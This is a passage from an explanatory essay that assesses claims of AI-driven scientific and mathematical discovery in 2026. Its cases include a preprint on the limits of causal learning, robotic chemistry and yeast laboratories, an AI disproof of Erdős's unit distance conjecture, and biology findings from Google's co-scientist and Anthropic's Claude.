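In their May 2026 preprint, Roy and Parbhoo claim to prove that the usual methods of training cannot overcome this. Their theorem covers models that score an answer by multiplying a list of *features*, numbers that describe the text, by a list of weights. If two competing answers have almost the same features, the model must give them almost the same score. The difference between the scores is at most

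*B*κ√(2δ)

where *B* limits the size of the weights, κ limits the size of the features, and δ measures how different the two texts are, with 0 meaning identical. In a larger causal system, the list of correlations gets longer roughly with the square of the number of variables, while the decisive part of the answer stays about the same length. So δ shrinks, and doubling the number of variables halves the largest possible difference between the scores.

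The mathematics is simple and sound, but the bound applies to language models only under strong assumptions. The main one is that training happens in the *lazy regime*, where the weights change so little that the features stay practically fixed. Roy and Parbhoo acknowledge that a network has to leave this regime to learn new ways of representing its input. They ask whether leaving it would remove the limit, but don't answer the question.

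They also assume that the two competing chains of reasoning are identical until the last step. If a model tried possible graphs one by one, the chains would differ much earlier, so δ would be larger. The theorem also only limits how much higher a model scores the right answer than the wrong one, and a model that scores it only slightly higher may still give it.

One of the preprint's examples does not fit the theorem. The graphs A → B → C and A ← B → C are Markov equivalent, as the diary shows, but the preprint states that they are not and presents them as "near-misses" with identical descriptions and opposite correct answers. A claim in Corr2Cause counts as true only if it holds in every graph that fits the description, so the same description and claim can't have two different right answers. No learner could distinguish these graphs using correlations alone, and this was well known before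 the theorem.

Roy and Parbhoo propose a remedy that leaves the model's weights unchanged and asks the model many small questions. The model first suggests candidate graphs. A separate program then picks a question for which the graphs imply different answers, such as "does C change if someone sets A?" The program assumes that the model is right 90% of the time, so each answer raises the probability of the graphs that match it ninefold relative to those that don't. This procedure raised the F1 score of GLM-5.1, an open model released in 2026, from 34.2 to 93.2 on Corr2Cause.

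These are "interventions" only in a loose sense, because nobody changes anything in the world. If the letters stood for scarves, weather and attacks, the model could answer a question about setting A only from the same list of correlations, which fits several graphs. Corr2Cause never requires choosing between graphs that fit equally well, so a good score there shows that breaking up the problem helps the model reason, not that questions to a model can replace experiments.

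Roy and Parbhoo also tested their procedure on larger systems, of 7 to 24 variables, where it did much better than fine-tuned models. They say the correct answer to every test item in this set is "no". A program that always answered "no" would then score 100%, compared with the 86% they report for their best model, so the comparison is difficult to interpret. They leave text about the real world to future research.

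Yanjiang (2026) takes the result much further in *Why LLMs Can’t See Cause*, a forum post about the preprint, claiming that a model that had learned every statistical pattern in nature could not tell whether the cock's crow makes the sun rise. Yanjiang admits that the proof covers only the lazy regime, but argues that the limit comes from the data, which contain no information about causal direction. This is often right for pure correlations. But Yanjiang imagines a model trained on every scientific paper with all mention of experiments removed, and nobody trains models on papers like that.

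### Experiments in the training text

Scientific papers report many interventions. When the Albany group gave some patients fish oil and others olive oil, they measured something close to P(C|do(A)). Anyone who reads their article learns the result, and so does a language model trained on it. The model's training text therefore includes the results of other people's interventions, even though the model performs none itself during training.

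Training on thousands of reports of experiments gives a model many causal links that it could not have worked out from correlations. But the model is recalling these links, and finding one that nobody has stated usually takes a new experiment. The model might at least be able to plan that experiment, given the reports it was trained on.

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Andrew Lampinen and colleagues trained software agents only to imitate records of an expert's experiments. If the agents could intervene for themselves during the test, they could experiment on new variables, and find and use causal links that were missing from their training data. Ordinary language models could also apply a strategy for experimenting to new problems when the prompt contained a few worked examples with explanations. So a model trained on text can still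 learn how to find causes, but it needs a way to act before it can find new ones.

Researchers can also train models on simulated interventions. In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) had language models write small computer programs one variable at a time, with each variable depending on others. Changing one variable and running the program gives the correct answer to any what-if question, so this method can provide unlimited training problems with known answers. Real data rarely provide such answers, because nobody can see how large a patient's tumour would have been on a drug the patient never took.

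Astorga and colleagues trained a model on systems with meaningless variable names. They found that it improved on problems about medical terms it had not seen, including problems written in ordinary language, and concluded that it had learned something about causal reasoning itself, not just facts about medicine. But each problem describes the whole causal system. As in the word problems of Maasch and colleagues, the model calculates the effects of an intervention and does not have to discover which variables affect which.

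In 2026, several groups connected language models to laboratories, where the systems could have real experiments run.

### A chemistry laboratory run largely by AI

Molecule.one, a Polish start-up, built a robotic laboratory to be controlled mainly by AI models. Its platform, Maria, combines chemistry models with machines that run large numbers of very small reactions. In June 2026, Molecule.one and OpenAI announced results from connecting Maria to the language model GPT-5.4.

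OpenAI and Molecule.one worked on Chan–Lam coupling, a reaction that joins carbon to nitrogen, a bond found in many medicines. OpenAI says the reaction had given low yields with primary sulfonamides, a family of molecules important in drugs for cancer and infections. According to R&D World's *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist*, GPT-5.4 proposed both the topic and the hypothesis that mild oxidants similar to the compound TEMPO would raise the yield. Over 10,080 reactions, the average yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%. When chemists repeated 14 of the combinations by hand, 11 gave higher yields with the change, and in eight the yield more than doubled.

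The experiments tested this causal link by intervention. Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* credits GPT-5.4 and Maria with choosing the research area, rating the proposals and running the experiments. The company's chief executive, Piotr Byrski, told R&D World that people wrote the prompts, made small corrections to the procedures, approved the experiments, checked the results by hand and wrote the paper. He called the use of TEMPO in this reaction "underexplored" and said that nobody had tested it broadly before. His wording does not rule out an earlier, neglected report, like Vosgerau's on magnesium.

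The second, more ambitious project began on 2 October 2026, when Google and Molecule.one connected Maria to Google's language model Gemini 4 Argon and asked the system to propose its own research direction. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *从提出构想到试验分析，AI 已能自主推进化学发现*, the researchers suggested looking for valuable new reagents that could make new kinds of reaction possible. To keep costs down, they required a "one-pot" method, in which every step takes place in the same container.

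Within three days the system had an idea and a detailed plan. It proposed removing a single nitrogen atom from a molecule so that two common building blocks would be joined by a bond between carbon atoms. Many drugs contain such structures. Chemists call this kind of precise change to a molecule's framework *skeletal editing*, and the team's paper calls it a holy grail of organic chemistry.

On 12 October, Maria took half an hour to plan 384 experiments, each with two different starting compounds. Human chemists adjusted the plan, and the robots started work two days later. The reactions produced some promising intermediate products but did not move the nitrogen atom.

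Chemists analysed the products and found the reason. Nearly all the experiments used the same two ingredients, and these reacted badly with each other. Neither the chemists who had checked the plan nor the AI system had noticed this beforehand.

As with the contraceptive pill, the plan left out one way that part of it affected another. The fault was also hard to find because nearly every reaction contained both ingredients, and comparing those reactions with each other could not show what effect the pair had. In the same way, the woman could learn nothing about the effect of scarves from a diary in which she wore one every day.

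One of the reactions the AI had planned did not use that combination, and it worked. The chemists ran some checks themselves, then had Gemini and Maria plan another round that replaced the problem ingredient and changed other conditions. This time 37 of 96 attempts succeeded. In the final round, six of seven one-pot reactions gave the intended product. By 1 November, the team had shown that the method worked with a wide range of starting compounds.

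The AI system proposed the reaction, within limits people had set, and did most of the planning. The robots ran most of the tests. People diagnosed the failure, and this may have been the most important step, because otherwise the next round would probably have used the same ingredients. UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* reports that the system also made mistakes about the scientific papers it cited.

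The main novelty is a cheaper and simpler way to make certain molecules. Inc. Russia reports that the team made 52 compounds and that 39 of them had no exact match in two large commercial catalogues. *Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI* identifies the catalogues as Enamine REAL and Freedom Space 5.0. A compound missing from a catalogue may still appear in a journal, and making a new compound doesn't require a new kind of reaction. The more interesting claim is that the method uses a reagent costing less than a tenth as much as the specialised alternative. But the aim was not new, since an alternative already existed, and nobody has yet tested the method in industry.

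It was probably a composed link of steps that chemists had already described separately. If so, it is a much better answer to Patel than a fluent suggestion, because laboratory tests showed that the steps work together. The first 384 experiments show why testing was necessary, since those reactions should also have worked according to the system's reasoning.

### Logic programs and yeast

Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden built a system that does not rely on a language model to come up with hypotheses, because language models can be inconsistent and make unsupported claims. The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn* describes their work on brewer's yeast, one of the most thoroughly studied organisms in biology.

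Instead, they assembled about 60,000 known relationships about the yeast's traits and chemistry in a form a computer can search. They then used *inductive logic programming*, a method for finding explicit rules that account for a set of facts. This produced 735 logic programs, which the researchers combined with measurements of the substances inside the cells to obtain 1,933 hypotheses about 16 amino acids. They used the language model only after that, to help design experiments the laboratory could carry out and to translate them into instructions for the machines.

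The researchers chose to test hypotheses about five of the amino acids. The robots added each amino acid to yeast stressed by another chemical and measured how well the cells grew. Arginine and caffeine together harmed growth more than their separate effects would predict. Arginine did not protect the yeast from lithium, although the system had predicted it would.

In another test, glutamate made the cells more sensitive to a chemical called spermine. The system had also predicted that glutamate would build up inside the cells, but it didn't. The researchers think a substance made from glutamate may be responsible for the increased sensitivity. Unlike the Albany trial, this experiment measured the middle of the causal chain as well as the ends, so it showed that the proposed explanation was wrong even though adding glutamate had an effect.

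The most interesting result came from a failed prediction. The system had predicted that glutamate would protect yeast against formic acid, but the experiment did not support the proposed mechanism. The researchers fed the new measurements back into the system, and a statistical program ranked the substances in the cells by how well they might explain resistance to the acid. The ranking pointed to aminoadipate, which yeast makes while producing the amino acid lysine.

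At this stage the evidence was only a correlation. Aminoadipate might have protected the cells, or it might have been a by-product of whatever did. The system then had the robots add it to yeast along with formic acid, and growth improved by about 7% for each extra millimole per litre of aminoadipate. The researchers describe this as the first demonstration that aminoadipate can protect yeast from formic acid.

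If they are right, the link was unstated and, unlike the chemistry project's reaction, did not come from chaining known steps. But the idea came from laboratory measurements and a statistical ranking, not from a language model, which helped turn hypotheses into experiments. The study is therefore good evidence that an automated system can find a new cause, but weak evidence that a language model can find one in what it has read.

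People still moved sample plates between machines, refilled supplies and decided what the system should study. The system did save them some work by keeping the results of failed experiments. An earlier experiment had used proline as a control, so when the system later suggested that proline might help yeast resist formic acid, its database already held suitable measurements. Those measurements contradicted the idea, and the system gave the new experiment a lower priority.

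## The unit distance conjecture: number theory applied to plane geometry

In May 2026, a language model settled a famous question about points on a plane, using a branch of number theory that nobody had successfully applied to it before. This link between two fields is mathematical rather than causal, but it matters here because novelty is easier to judge in mathematics than in medicine. The chain from the contraceptive pill to blood clots led to a false conclusion, but valid steps from true statements can't, so experts can check a proof without running a trial. They can also search the earlier literature for the same result, and they would have been unlikely to miss it on a problem this well known.

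### Pairs of points one unit apart

In 1946, the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among *n* points on a plane. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* gives the example of nine dots. A straight line has eight such pairs, and a three-by-three grid has 12. In general, a line of *n* points has *n* − 1 pairs, and a large square grid has about 2*n*.

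Erdős got more pairs by shrinking the grid so that one unit stretches across several squares. Suppose one unit is √65 times the distance between neighbouring grid points. Since 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², moving one step across and eight steps up takes you one unit away, and so does moving four across and seven up. Counting every direction, there are 16 such moves, compared with four in a grid whose neighbouring points are one unit apart. In a large grid, nearly every point has 16 partners, which makes about 8*n* pairs. Using 1,105 instead of 65 gives 32 moves, but they span more squares, so the grid has to be larger before most of them stay inside it.

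With the best choice of spacing, the number of pairs grows like

*n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*)

where *C* is a positive constant. The extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, though very slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, and eventually offered $500 for a proof or disproof. In 1984, Spencer, Szemerédi and Trotter proved that the number of pairs is at most a constant times *n*^(4/3). Nobody has improved that exponent since.

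The model disproved Erdős's conjecture by showing that, for some fixed number δ above zero, there are arbitrarily large sets of *n* points with at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs at unit distance. The model's proof did not give a value for δ, but within days *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (Sawin, 2026) showed that δ can be 0.014114.

According to The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*, Will Sawin, a number theorist at Princeton, describes this as about one percent more pairs each time the number of points doubles, on top of the doubling of pairs that would happen anyway. If each doubling multiplies the average number of partners per point by 1.01, then 2^δ = 1.01, so δ = log 1.01 / log 2, or about 0.014.

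At that rate, the number of points has to grow about 2 × 10²¹-fold before the average number of partners doubles. The gain matters because it stays the same each time the number of points doubles, while the gain from Erdős's grid shrinks towards zero. The 1984 upper bound allows a gain of up to 26% per doubling, so the best possible exponent is still unknown.

### Richer number systems

The 16 moves for 65 come from factorising 65. The grid point *a* steps across and *b* steps up corresponds to the complex number *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. The squared length of a move is *a*² + *b*² = (*a* + *bi*)(*a* − *bi*). Some primes can be factorised into these complex numbers, though not into smaller whole numbers. For example, 5 = (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*) and 13 = (3 + 2*i*)(3 − 2*i*). Mathematicians say such primes *split*.

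Multiplying one factor of 5 by one factor of 13 gives a move with squared length 65. For example, (2 + *i*)(3 + 2*i*) = 4 + 7*i* and (2 + *i*)(3 − 2*i*) = 8 − *i*. Two choices for each prime give four products, and quarter turns of these give all 16 moves. Each further prime that splits doubles the number of moves.

A *number field* adds new numbers, such as *i* or √2, to the ordinary fractions in a way that still allows adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing. Its *degree* is how many fractions it takes to specify one of its numbers. Adding *i* gives a field of degree two, and adding √2 as well gives degree four.

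A richer field can give more moves of the same length. With whole-number coordinates, 17 is a sum of two squares only as 1² + 4², which gives eight moves of length √17. If the coordinates can include whole multiples of √2, then 17 is also 3² + (2√2)², which gives eight more moves, for a total of 16. The prime 17 now factors as (5 + 2√2)(5 − 2√2), and each factor splits again once *i* is available, so one prime gives two choices instead of one.

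However, these points crowd together. The number 3 − 2√2 is about 0.17, its square is about 0.03, and higher powers are smaller still, so any patch of the plane contains infinitely many points. To get a finite set, mathematicians give each number a second version in which −√2 replaces √2, and keep only the numbers for which both versions are fairly small. The second version of 3 − 2√2 is about 5.8, and that of its square is about 34, so this rule soon excludes the higher powers. Together, the two versions give each number four coordinates. The numbers then form a grid in four dimensions, and the points on the plane are a projection of that grid.

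In the fields used for the proof, a move of length one in one version has length one in every version, so most points well inside the chosen region have their partners inside it too.

### Why one richer field was not enough

The obvious extension of Erdős's idea, choosing one richer field and taking more and more of its points, does not improve his bound. Sawin explains why in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), a paper by nine mathematicians that accompanies the model's proof. More moves require more primes that split, and once the small ones run out, the larger ones make the moves longer, so the set needs more points. Primes become rarer at essentially the same rate in every number field, so the calculation always gives Erdős's bound. Someone who tried a field of degree four and then one of degree six would see no improvement, and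 so would have no reason to try degree 600.

The model instead kept the region and the primes fixed and used fields of higher and higher degree. Suppose a field of degree *d* does not contain *i*, and 101 splits as far as possible once *i* is added. Then 101 gives *d* separate choices between two factors, or 2^*d* combinations, without a larger prime. Using each factor several times gives even more combinations.

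The number of points also grows exponentially with *d*. Suppose the set has at most *A*^*d* points, and each has at least *B*^*d* partners on average, where *B* is greater than 1. The average number of partners is then at least *n*^δ, with

δ = log *B* / log *A*

This doesn't depend on *d*, so the advantage doesn't shrink as the sets grow. For example, if *A* were 1,000 and *B* were 1.1, δ would be about 0.014.

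The hard part is keeping *B* above 1, for two reasons. First, in a richer field, a combination of prime factors doesn't always correspond to an actual number. These combinations fall into a limited number of types, and the number of types is called the *class number*. If there are many more combinations than types, many combinations must share a type, and comparing those with each other produces actual moves of length one. Second, fields of high degree usually have a large *discriminant*, which means their points are spread thinly in the higher-dimensional space. Both problems stay manageable if the discriminant grows only exponentially with the degree.

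Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had proved that there are endless towers of such fields, in which each field contains the one below. The symmetries of a tower form a group, which mathematicians describe by a set of basic symmetries, the *generators*, and the equations they satisfy, the *relations*. If the group has *g* generators and at most *g*²/4 relations, it is infinite and the tower never ends. In the companion paper's example, the group has five generators. Requiring 101 to split completely at every level brings the number of relations to at most six, which is below the limit of 5²/4 = 6.25.

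### How the proof was produced and checked

On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had found the proof during a test on a collection of Erdős problems. The company says it had trained the model for general reasoning, not specifically for mathematics. Sawin says that Lijie Chen of OpenAI ran the model, and that Chen's colleagues Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked the result. According to the companion paper, the model produced the mathematics in one attempt, and people then improved the presentation using OpenAI's Codex.

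OpenAI also asked outside mathematicians to check the proof. They published a complete, simpler version, so accepting the result doesn't require trusting the company. The model's proof uses several primes that split, while theirs needs only one, an idea Sawin had after reading the original. Victor Wang, one of the nine mathematicians, writes that the argument takes a few pages and requires one or two semesters of graduate algebraic number theory.

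Someone has also checked a weaker result in Lean, a program that verifies each step of a proof. The project's entry on Reservoir, an index of Lean projects, describes a simpler argument by Levent Alpöge that contradicts Erdős's original bound but does not establish a fixed δ.

Less is known about how the model found the idea. Scientific American reports that outside experts saw only an edited version of its chain of thought. That version includes a remark that the best arrangements might involve numbers of enormous degree, which could be "a source of possible counterexamples". Arul Shankar, another of the nine, noticed that the model spent most of its effort trying to disprove the conjecture, went through many ideas quickly, and became methodical once it reached the crucial one.

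A second system later reached a similar idea. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a program that runs many copies of a model over repeated rounds and passes on partial results and failed attempts. After OpenAI's announcement, its developers ran it on the unit distance problem with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and no internet access. After 15 rounds, the program had produced a 22-page draft with the same central structure. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out before the announcement, so its training text probably didn't contain the proof. But the developers already knew that a model could solve the problem, and the paper doesn't report that outside experts checked the draft.

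### Why people had missed it

Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester runs a website that tracks Erdős's problems. He says that to solve this one, a good mathematician would have had to spend significant time on it, try seriously to disprove the conjecture, believe that other number fields were worth exploring, and know enough class field theory to see that suitable towers exist.

His colleagues' accounts show how rarely these conditions occurred together. Tim Gowers, a Fields medalist, had thought about the problem a little, but it never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture. Jacob Tsimerman did look for a counterexample in number fields, but only in those of bounded degree. He had considered letting the degree grow, but found it "very scary" because it often doesn't work out. Shankar and Melanie Matchett Wood, both number theorists, had not heard of the problem. Wood believes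 that a group with the expertise of the nine would have found a counterexample if it had spent as much time looking as the nine spent on the model's proof. She adds that without the proof, they would have had no particular reason to look.

Daniel Litt, who also checked the proof for OpenAI, called it the first result produced autonomously by an AI that he found exciting in itself. He suggests that such problems stay open because people settle on a wrong belief or because the solution needs ideas from an unfamiliar field. If so, he writes, mathematics has lost some good work to specialisation. His explanation resembles Swanson's undiscovered public knowledge, but Litt describes people who rarely work on each other's problems.

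Gowers tried to estimate how hard the proof was to find. He imagines giving an expert just enough hints, written as *k* binary digits, to reconstruct the proof in time *t*. An expert without the hints could try every possible set of them, so Gowers suggests a difficulty of roughly 2^*k* + *t*, adjusted for hints that are short but surprising. The first hint would be to look for a counterexample. Later hints would be to generalise Erdős's grid, and to let the degree of the fields grow while keeping the primes bounded. He guesses that the hints would be fairly short in total, and much shorter than those for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof on a related problem about distances.

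Gowers was relieved that the model had found a counterexample, because he could imagine a computer finding one by trying many things and getting lucky. But he wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the Annals of Mathematics, one of the field's top journals, "without any hesitation" if a person had submitted it.

### Whether combining known tools is original

Nearly every part of the proof already had a use somewhere else. The companion paper and Sawin's paper trace the main ones:

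| Part of the proof | Earlier work |
|---|---|
| Points on the plane from a number field | Erdős's grid, which corresponds to the field with *i* |
| Sorting combinations of primes by type | Ellenberg and Venkatesh, in a study of class groups |
| Endless towers of suitable fields | Golod and Shafarevich |
| Towers in which chosen primes split | Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna |
| High-dimensional grids from such towers | Lenstra, for codes, and Litsyn and Tsfasman, for packing spheres |

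Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". According to the magazine, the tools were not novel, although their application to this problem appears to be. Using number fields to look for a counterexample was not entirely new either, since Tsimerman had tried it. The growing degree of the number fields was a new ingredient, according to the companion paper.

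The proof introduces no new tools, which is a fair criticism of its depth. Bloom writes that some people in the field may be disappointed, because a proof of the conjecture would probably have required powerful new geometric ideas, and this construction provides none. But he gives a "moderated yes" to whether it has taught mathematicians something about the problem, since it shows that number theory is more relevant to such questions than they had suspected.

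However, this is a poor argument against novelty, because every theorem follows from statements that mathematicians already accept. If following from known facts made a result old, no proof would ever be new. A better test is whether anyone had stated the result before and whether capable people had failed to find it. Nobody had stated this one, and Noga Alon, a leading expert and the companion paper's first-named author, believes that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem.

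People also don't usually apply the stricter standard to each other. A week after OpenAI's announcement, Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026) used related ideas to disprove a version of another conjecture associated with Erdős, in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) parodied the commentary on AI proofs by remarking that the ideas for this "human-generated" proof had already existed, but that the right combination was hard to find. Similarly, according to an article from the Mathematical Association of America (MAA), a graduate student who had produced the original result would now be a celebrity.

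The unit distance proof is therefore a clear case of method transfer, and a much harder one than OMEGA's exercise of applying common divisors to polynomials. It also partly meets Wolf's demand that a breakthrough go against what everyone has learned, because it contradicts a conjecture most experts believed. But Erdős posed the question, and OpenAI chose to put it to the model. The proof does not show that a model would come up with such a question itself, or notice a useful connection while working on something else.

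The evidence that the model combined the parts is also stronger than the evidence about where it got them. Wood points out that its paper did not credit closely related work. A person who left out those references might not have known about them, but the model was probably trained on many of them. Wang thinks the chain of thought suggests that the model recalled the towers of Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. If so, it did what any well-read mathematician does, but proper credit would still have made it easier to see which step was new.

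### False alarms and failed attempts

Earlier claims show why a literature search is necessary. In 2025, an OpenAI vice president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but the model had found existing solutions, as Smithsonian Magazine explains. That December, two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, believed that a model had solved problem 333 on Bloom's website. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, another user pointed out within hours that Erdős had published the solution in 1977. Like Vosgerau's report on magnesium, the solution was in print but hard to find.

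Successes also attract more attention than failures. Quanta Magazine reports that in January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind went through 700 problems marked as open, solving four and finding forgotten solutions to nine more. In May, another DeepMind team announced that its best system had solved nine of 353, at a few hundred dollars per problem. These results are useful, but a mathematician who gives a model an open problem should still expect it to fail most of the time. Wood also warns that models often produce supposed proofs that turn out to be wrong, and that a convincing false proof may be easier to produce than a correct one.

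Price had more success with problem 1196, which concerns sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. He gave it to GPT-5.4 Pro in the spring of 2026. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) reports that people had worked on the problem for 60 years using methods based on probability, and that the model took a different approach and found a proof of less than a page. Price and Barreto later published a paper on it with Terence Tao, Jared Lichtman and other mathematicians. This is some evidence that a model can find a new approach to a problem even when human experts have agreed on another.

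### Claims since May

In July 2026, mathematicians published *The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem*, on a problem about pairs of points and lines. They had planned to adapt a known construction to number fields, but GPT-5.6 Pro suggested replacing it with a particular high-dimensional grid, which changed the exponent from 4/5 to the best possible value, 2/3. People had chosen the setting, as they had in the chemistry project, but the paper credits this "decisive new idea" entirely to the model.

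That month, OpenAI also announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the *cycle double cover conjecture*. The conjecture concerns graphs, which are networks of points joined by edges. It states that if removing any single edge never disconnects part of the graph, a collection of closed loops can cover every edge exactly twice. According to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, all it took was telling the model not to give up. Similarly, Barreto and Price had found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that nobody knew the answer. Some earlier failures may therefore have happened because the models stopped too soon.

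On 1 August, OpenAI claimed ten more advances by a model called Astra, including solutions to three Erdős problems. Quanta Magazine reported the announcement two days later but did not describe any outside checks of them.

OpenAI made its most ambitious claim on 8 September. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, along with a version in Lean. According to The Brighter Side's *Can AI solve a Millennium Prize problem?*, the fluid in the proof starts at rest, and a smooth outside force sets it moving. It forms a shrinking vortex whose speed grows without limit in a finite time, although its total energy stays finite.

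NDTV Profit's *$1 Million Math Mystery Solved By 10,000 AI Agents In 88 Hours?* reports that about 10,000 copies of the model exchanged nearly 2.7 million messages before reaching the solution. Checking it with Lean took another 17 hours. Lean can confirm that the steps are valid, but people still have to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute awards the million-dollar prize only after publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance. OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the money.

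NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that by 22 September mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct but had learned little from its 166 pages. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought it could help the field after "some serious re-writing". The unit distance proof had been much more useful to the field, since people had simplified it and applied its ideas to another problem within about a week.

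Its originality is also harder to judge. NPR reports that human mathematicians were close to a solution, and The Brighter Side says OpenAI started its project after hearing rumours that people elsewhere had solved major problems. Howlett's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* also reports rumours about the proof's origins, and says OpenAI denied all the allegations. Even if the model worked entirely on its own, OpenAI had learned from the rumours about work elsewhere that a solution might be within reach, which in Gowers's terms is already a valuable hint.

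*OpenAI Model's Proof of Erdős Unit Distance Problem* (2026) reproduces a comment Gowers made in August that the most notable mathematical results from language models tended to be examples or counterexamples. The Navier–Stokes result fits this pattern because it constructs one flow that breaks down. Problem 1196 doesn't fit it, and neither does the cycle double cover conjecture if that proof is correct. François Charton of the start-up AxiomMath told Physics World in May that building new theories was "completely out of reach right now", and none of these later results is a new theory.

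## Biological findings and where the answers came from

Unlike a proof, a biological hypothesis usually needs an experiment to test it. Its origin can also be hard to trace, because part of the answer may be in an earlier paper, an unpublished draft or the wording of the prompt. For each claim below, it helps to ask what causal link it proposes, what was already published, what information the model received, who chose among its suggestions and what the experiments showed.

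### Borrowed tails

Bacteriophages, or phages, are viruses that infect bacteria. Many have a protein shell that holds their DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium and lets the DNA in. A tail usually fits only a few kinds of bacteria, which limits where a phage can spread.

cf-PICIs (capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands) are pieces of DNA found in bacteria that can carry antibiotic resistance genes from one bacterium to another. They build their own protein shells but cannot enter a new cell by themselves, according to the Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Україна. Biologists wanted to know how they get into different species.

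José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London began studying cf-PICIs in 2015 and eventually found in the laboratory that cf-PICI shells attach to tails made by phages. A cf-PICI with a tail from a different phage can enter a species it could not enter before.

Before the group made this public, Google approached Penadés about testing its *AI co-scientist*, in which several language models propose, assess and rank hypotheses. In a statement quoted in Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*, Penadés said his group realised it had to give the system questions the group had already explored. According to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025), the system received the research question, introduction and reference list from a study by his colleague da Costa. The study's results were still secret because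 of a pending patent.

Two days later, the system returned five hypotheses, and the top-ranked one matched the laboratory's finding. Penadés asked Google whether his unpublished data had leaked, and Google said it had not. The other four hypotheses also impressed him. In remarks quoted in *sparks of original thought*, an online forum discussion, he said they all made sense, and that his group had never thought of one of them and was now working on it.

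### The paper from 2023

The group had already published an important part of the answer, although its secret results had not leaked. Its 2023 paper showed that cf-PICIs take tails from phages, and the co-scientist had received it. The blogger David Gerard therefore wrote, in a headline quoted by ArnoldIT's *Google AI* (2025), that the system had solved the problem because the earlier paper had "the answer in it".

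In 2023, the researchers thought that cf-PICIs could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. Those phages can already infect that kind of bacterium, so their tails would mostly carry cf-PICIs into similar bacteria. The researchers discovered only later that cf-PICI shells also pick up tails floating outside cells, which may come from phages of other species.

Penadés replied that "everything was already published, but in different bits", and that the system had put the bits together. He was describing a composed link. Published work had shown that cf-PICIs use phage tails, and that the tail helps determine which bacteria a phage can enter. It follows that a wider choice of tails would let cf-PICIs enter more species.

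It is also a case of leakage, because the material given to the system contained one of the two links. The reference list was another hint, because people who already knew the answer had compiled it for a paper explaining that answer.

The researchers had been held back by the assumption that cf-PICIs could use only tails from inside their own cell, and the system may have succeeded because it overlooked that assumption. If the assumption had been true, the same hypothesis would have sounded just as convincing and been wrong. We can't tell from a single success whether the system had a reason to doubt the assumption or simply missed it.

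News reports emphasized the contrast between two days and ten years, including Live Science's *Google's AI 'co-scientist' cracked 10-year superbug problem in just 2 days*. But the system started from what the researchers had learned in the first eight of those years, before the 2023 paper came out. The ten years also included the experiments, which Live Science notes would still have been necessary if the researchers had used the AI from the start.

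Still, the case is stronger than many claims about AI discoveries. The system ranked the hypotheses itself, so nobody could pick one that happened to fit from a long list afterwards. The laboratory had also confirmed the mechanism before the system proposed it. Maria Liakata, who studies language processing at Queen Mary University of London, told Horizons she was not surprised that an AI could create new knowledge by combining existing information. But she urged caution and called the Google study "more of a showcase paper".

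Google DeepMind (2026) published its latest research on the system in Nature in May and made a version available to individual researchers. The project had also used the system to look for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Scientists chose which of its suggestions to test, and those drugs slowed tumour cells in the laboratory. Unlike the cf-PICI test, these experiments tested predictions whose results nobody knew yet. But because experts picked the candidates, the successes don't show how good the system's other suggestions were.

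### Repeated DNA beside an enzyme

In September 2026, Anthropic announced a finding from its new biology laboratory. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) claims that the company's AI model, Claude, found the enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

Claude searched for *reverse transcriptases*, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. RNA is a molecule similar to DNA, and one of its roles in cells is to carry genetic instructions. According to *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, a CNN report published by Scripps News, Claude was prompted to find "interesting new examples" of these enzymes in a huge database of DNA sequences. About 950 copies of Claude worked for 21 hours. They collected more than 200,000 possible enzymes, narrowed these down to about 3,500 candidate systems and picked 20 for a closer look.

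One copy of Claude reported an unusual pattern in phages, in which the gene for a reverse transcriptase sat beside a gene for an unknown protein and a row of repeated DNA sequences, somewhat like the repeats in CRISPR. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, named the family ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. They explain that ordinary search programs sort sequences by features chosen in advance and so miss anything unexpected. Claude instead read the DNA itself, and the session transcripts record that it recognised the repeats there.

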